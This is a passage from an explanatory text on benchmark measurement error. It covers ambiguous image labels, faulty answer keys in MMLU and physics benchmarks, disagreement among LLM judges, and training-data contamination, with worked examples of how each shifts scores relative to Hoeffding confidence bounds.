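Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, point instead to photographs that show several objects when the original answer key accepts only one. By their count, 48% of the new images have more than one valid label, compared with 16% of the old ones. Accepting any valid label reduced the drop from 6–14 points to 0–11 points across 315 models.

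But the two counts come from separate labeling efforts, and the 16% looks too low. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) relabeled the original images and found several valid labels on 33.3% of them. If that is right, the two sets differ much less in this respect, and extra objects explain less of the gap. Engstrom and colleagues' account has better support, because the same workers rated old and new images side by side. The two explanations may overlap, since a cluttered photograph can also be harder for workers.

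The ranking of the models hardly changed. A bias that affects two models equally cancels when we subtract their scores, so the old test set predicted the models' ranking much better than their accuracy.

### Wrong answer keys

An automatic grader measures how often a model agrees with the answer key. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They estimate that 6.49% of the benchmark's questions are faulty, and in virology 57 of the 100 checked were. Some of the faulty questions have the wrong option in the key, and others have no correct option, several correct options or unclear wording.

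Let e be the share of faulty questions, a the model's accuracy on the sound ones, and b the rate at which it matches the answer key on the faulty ones. The expected score is (1 − e)a + eb, which differs from a by e(b − a). For a model with 90% accuracy on the sound questions, the difference is e(b − 0.9).

| Agreement with the key on faulty questions | Expected score | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.2% | −5.8 points |
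| 25%, as if guessing | 85.8% | −4.2 points |
| 90%, as on sound questions | 90.0% | 0 |
| 100%, as if it had memorized the key | 90.6% | +0.6 points |

Hoeffding's half-width for MMLU's 14,042 questions is 1.15 points, a fifth of the largest shift in the table. The true b is probably above zero, because an unclear question can still have the right key. In law and formal logic, some models matched the key at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones. Gema and colleagues suggest this may be a sign of memorization.

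An evaluator who knows e but not b can still give a valid interval. If a model scores 85%, its accuracy on the sound questions could be anywhere from 84.0% to 90.9%, even with no sampling error. Allowing for sampling error with Hoeffding's half-width widens this range to 82.7%–92.1%. Ten times as many questions, with the same share of faulty ones, would only narrow it to 83.6%–91.3%.

The shift can be much larger on difficult material. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists audited six benchmarks. On CMT-Benchmark, which has 50 problems in condensed-matter theory, they repaired 29 problems and dropped one. The score of the language model GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 61.0% to 87.2% under the same grader. This 26-point change is larger than Hoeffding's half-width of 19.2 points for 50 questions.

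The same model's rise from 47.3% to 78.7% on HLE-Physics is harder to interpret because the audit covered only questions that the model had failed on every attempt. Ansari and colleagues removed the faulty ones, which raises the score even if the questions the model passed have just as many faults. Graders can also make mistakes when the answer key is correct. On the PHYBench benchmark, the grading software gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had the same quantity written as √6P/18.

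Correcting a benchmark's errors can lower scores as well as raise them. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) tested 16 systems that translate questions into database queries. After experts corrected the benchmark, 12 systems scored higher and four scored lower, and the systems moved an average of five places in the ranking. The errors had biased the systems' scores by different amounts, so the bias did not cancel in comparisons between systems, whereas on ImageNet it largely had.

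### Judges that disagree

When a language model marks open-ended answers, the marks depend on which model the evaluator picked as judge. Some judges mark every system leniently. A judge may also favor particular systems more than other judges do, perhaps because of those systems' style, and that preference affects its marks on every question.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured this effect for 42 systems, made from 14 models with three prompt configurations each. Nine judges marked every answer from 0 to 5, three times over. The questions came from three public benchmarks and a set that Anand had chosen for its power to separate systems. With n questions, J judges and R repeats, the error variance of one system's average relative to the others is

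σ²(sq)/n + σ²(sj)/J + σ²(sqj)/(nJ) + σ²(e)/(nJR).

Here s stands for system, q for question and j for judge, so σ²(sj) is the variance from judges' preferences for particular systems. The term σ²(e) is the variance between a judge's repeated marks of the same answer. Every term except σ²(sj)/J shrinks as n grows. With a single judge, the error variance therefore can't fall below σ²(sj).

Anand calculates the smallest difference between two systems that is detectable from the marks at 95% confidence. On the benchmark MT-Bench with one judge, it is 0.63 points for 30 questions and 0.54 for the full 80. Anand's variance estimates imply that it would fall only to just under 0.5 with unlimited questions. Across the four question sets, the limit ranges from 0.40 to 1.09 points. All 17 published improvements that Anand found on MT-Bench were smaller than the benchmark's detectable difference.

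With 80 questions, Hoeffding's half-width for the difference between two systems answering the same questions is 1.5 points, which is wide enough to cover this disagreement. With 10,000 questions, it would be 0.14 points, less than a third of the limit for MT-Bench.

The size of the effect depends on the judges and their task. The nine judges included a deliberately weak one, an outdated one and a duplicate. If one judge scored unlimited questions, real differences between systems would account for 60% of the variance in MT-Bench scores based on the full panel, and 80% based on the six current judges. When judges only had to say which of two answers was better, the figure was 98.6%, though that test covered 11 systems. In that test, the judges favored whichever answer came first, which raised its win rate by 8.6 points. More questions don't remove that bias either, but showing each pair in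 both orders does.

These figures apply to comparisons between systems. If the same judge marks both systems, its general leniency cancels out, but the leniency still affects a comparison between one system's average and a fixed pass mark.

Adding judges also cannot correct an error they all share. When Anand went from ten articles and one judge to 50 articles and nine judges on a collection of article summaries, reliability (the share of variance due to real differences) rose from 0.71 to 0.96, but the rank correlation with human experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71. Feng and colleagues therefore treat the failure rate a judge reports and the true failure rate as separate quantities. Correcting the reported rate to estimate the true one removes the bias but widens the range, as described earlier.

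### Test questions in the training data

Training on the test questions raises a model's expected score on them but leaves Hoeffding's half-width unchanged.

*CleanScore* (2026) measured the effect of leaked questions by training four models on 100 test questions. Their accuracy on the leaked wording rose by 25 points relative to control questions. If a leak of all 500 questions raised a model's expected score from 70% to 95%, Hoeffding's half-width would stay at 6.1 points. The normal half-width would shrink from 4.0 to 1.9 points, so the contaminated score would look more precise than the uncontaminated one.

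Public models also show signs of such leaks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) gave four public base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, a few examples from each of 20 benchmarks. Some then wrote out other test questions, complete with options and answers, that were not in their input.

Rewording the questions is a common check, but it can miss most of the effect. In the *CleanScore* experiment, accuracy rose by 25 points on the original wording and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen, so comparing the two would reveal only about 6 points of the increase.

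*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compared an ordinary ranking of 47 public models with one that used paraphrases to control for contamination, and found a rank correlation of 0.997. The method also detected leaks in models contaminated on purpose. But if contaminated models keep most of their advantage on paraphrased questions, both rankings could favor them, and the high correlation would be less reassuring.

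### Is the bound still correct?

None of these cases contradicts the theorems behind the bounds. If the grades meet the conditions, the interval still covers some target at the stated rate.

| Problem | What the interval can still cover | What readers usually want |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered questions | Score over questions that would pass the same filter | Score over the questions people will ask |
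| Faulty answer key | Rate of agreement with the published key | Rate of correct answers |
| A single judge | Average mark that this judge would give | Quality of the answers |
| Questions in the training data | Score on these same questions over new runs | Score on questions the model has not seen |

The reply is correct, and sometimes the narrower target is the useful one. A company that lets one judge decide which answers reach its customers has good reason to estimate how often that judge will approve. The target is harder to use when the questions were filtered. Although Recht and colleagues had the original instructions and the same source of photographs, they could not draw a second sample from the population the ImageNet filter had defined. When questions are contaminated, the guarantee covers only how well a model answers questions it was trained on, which few leaderboard readers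 want to know.
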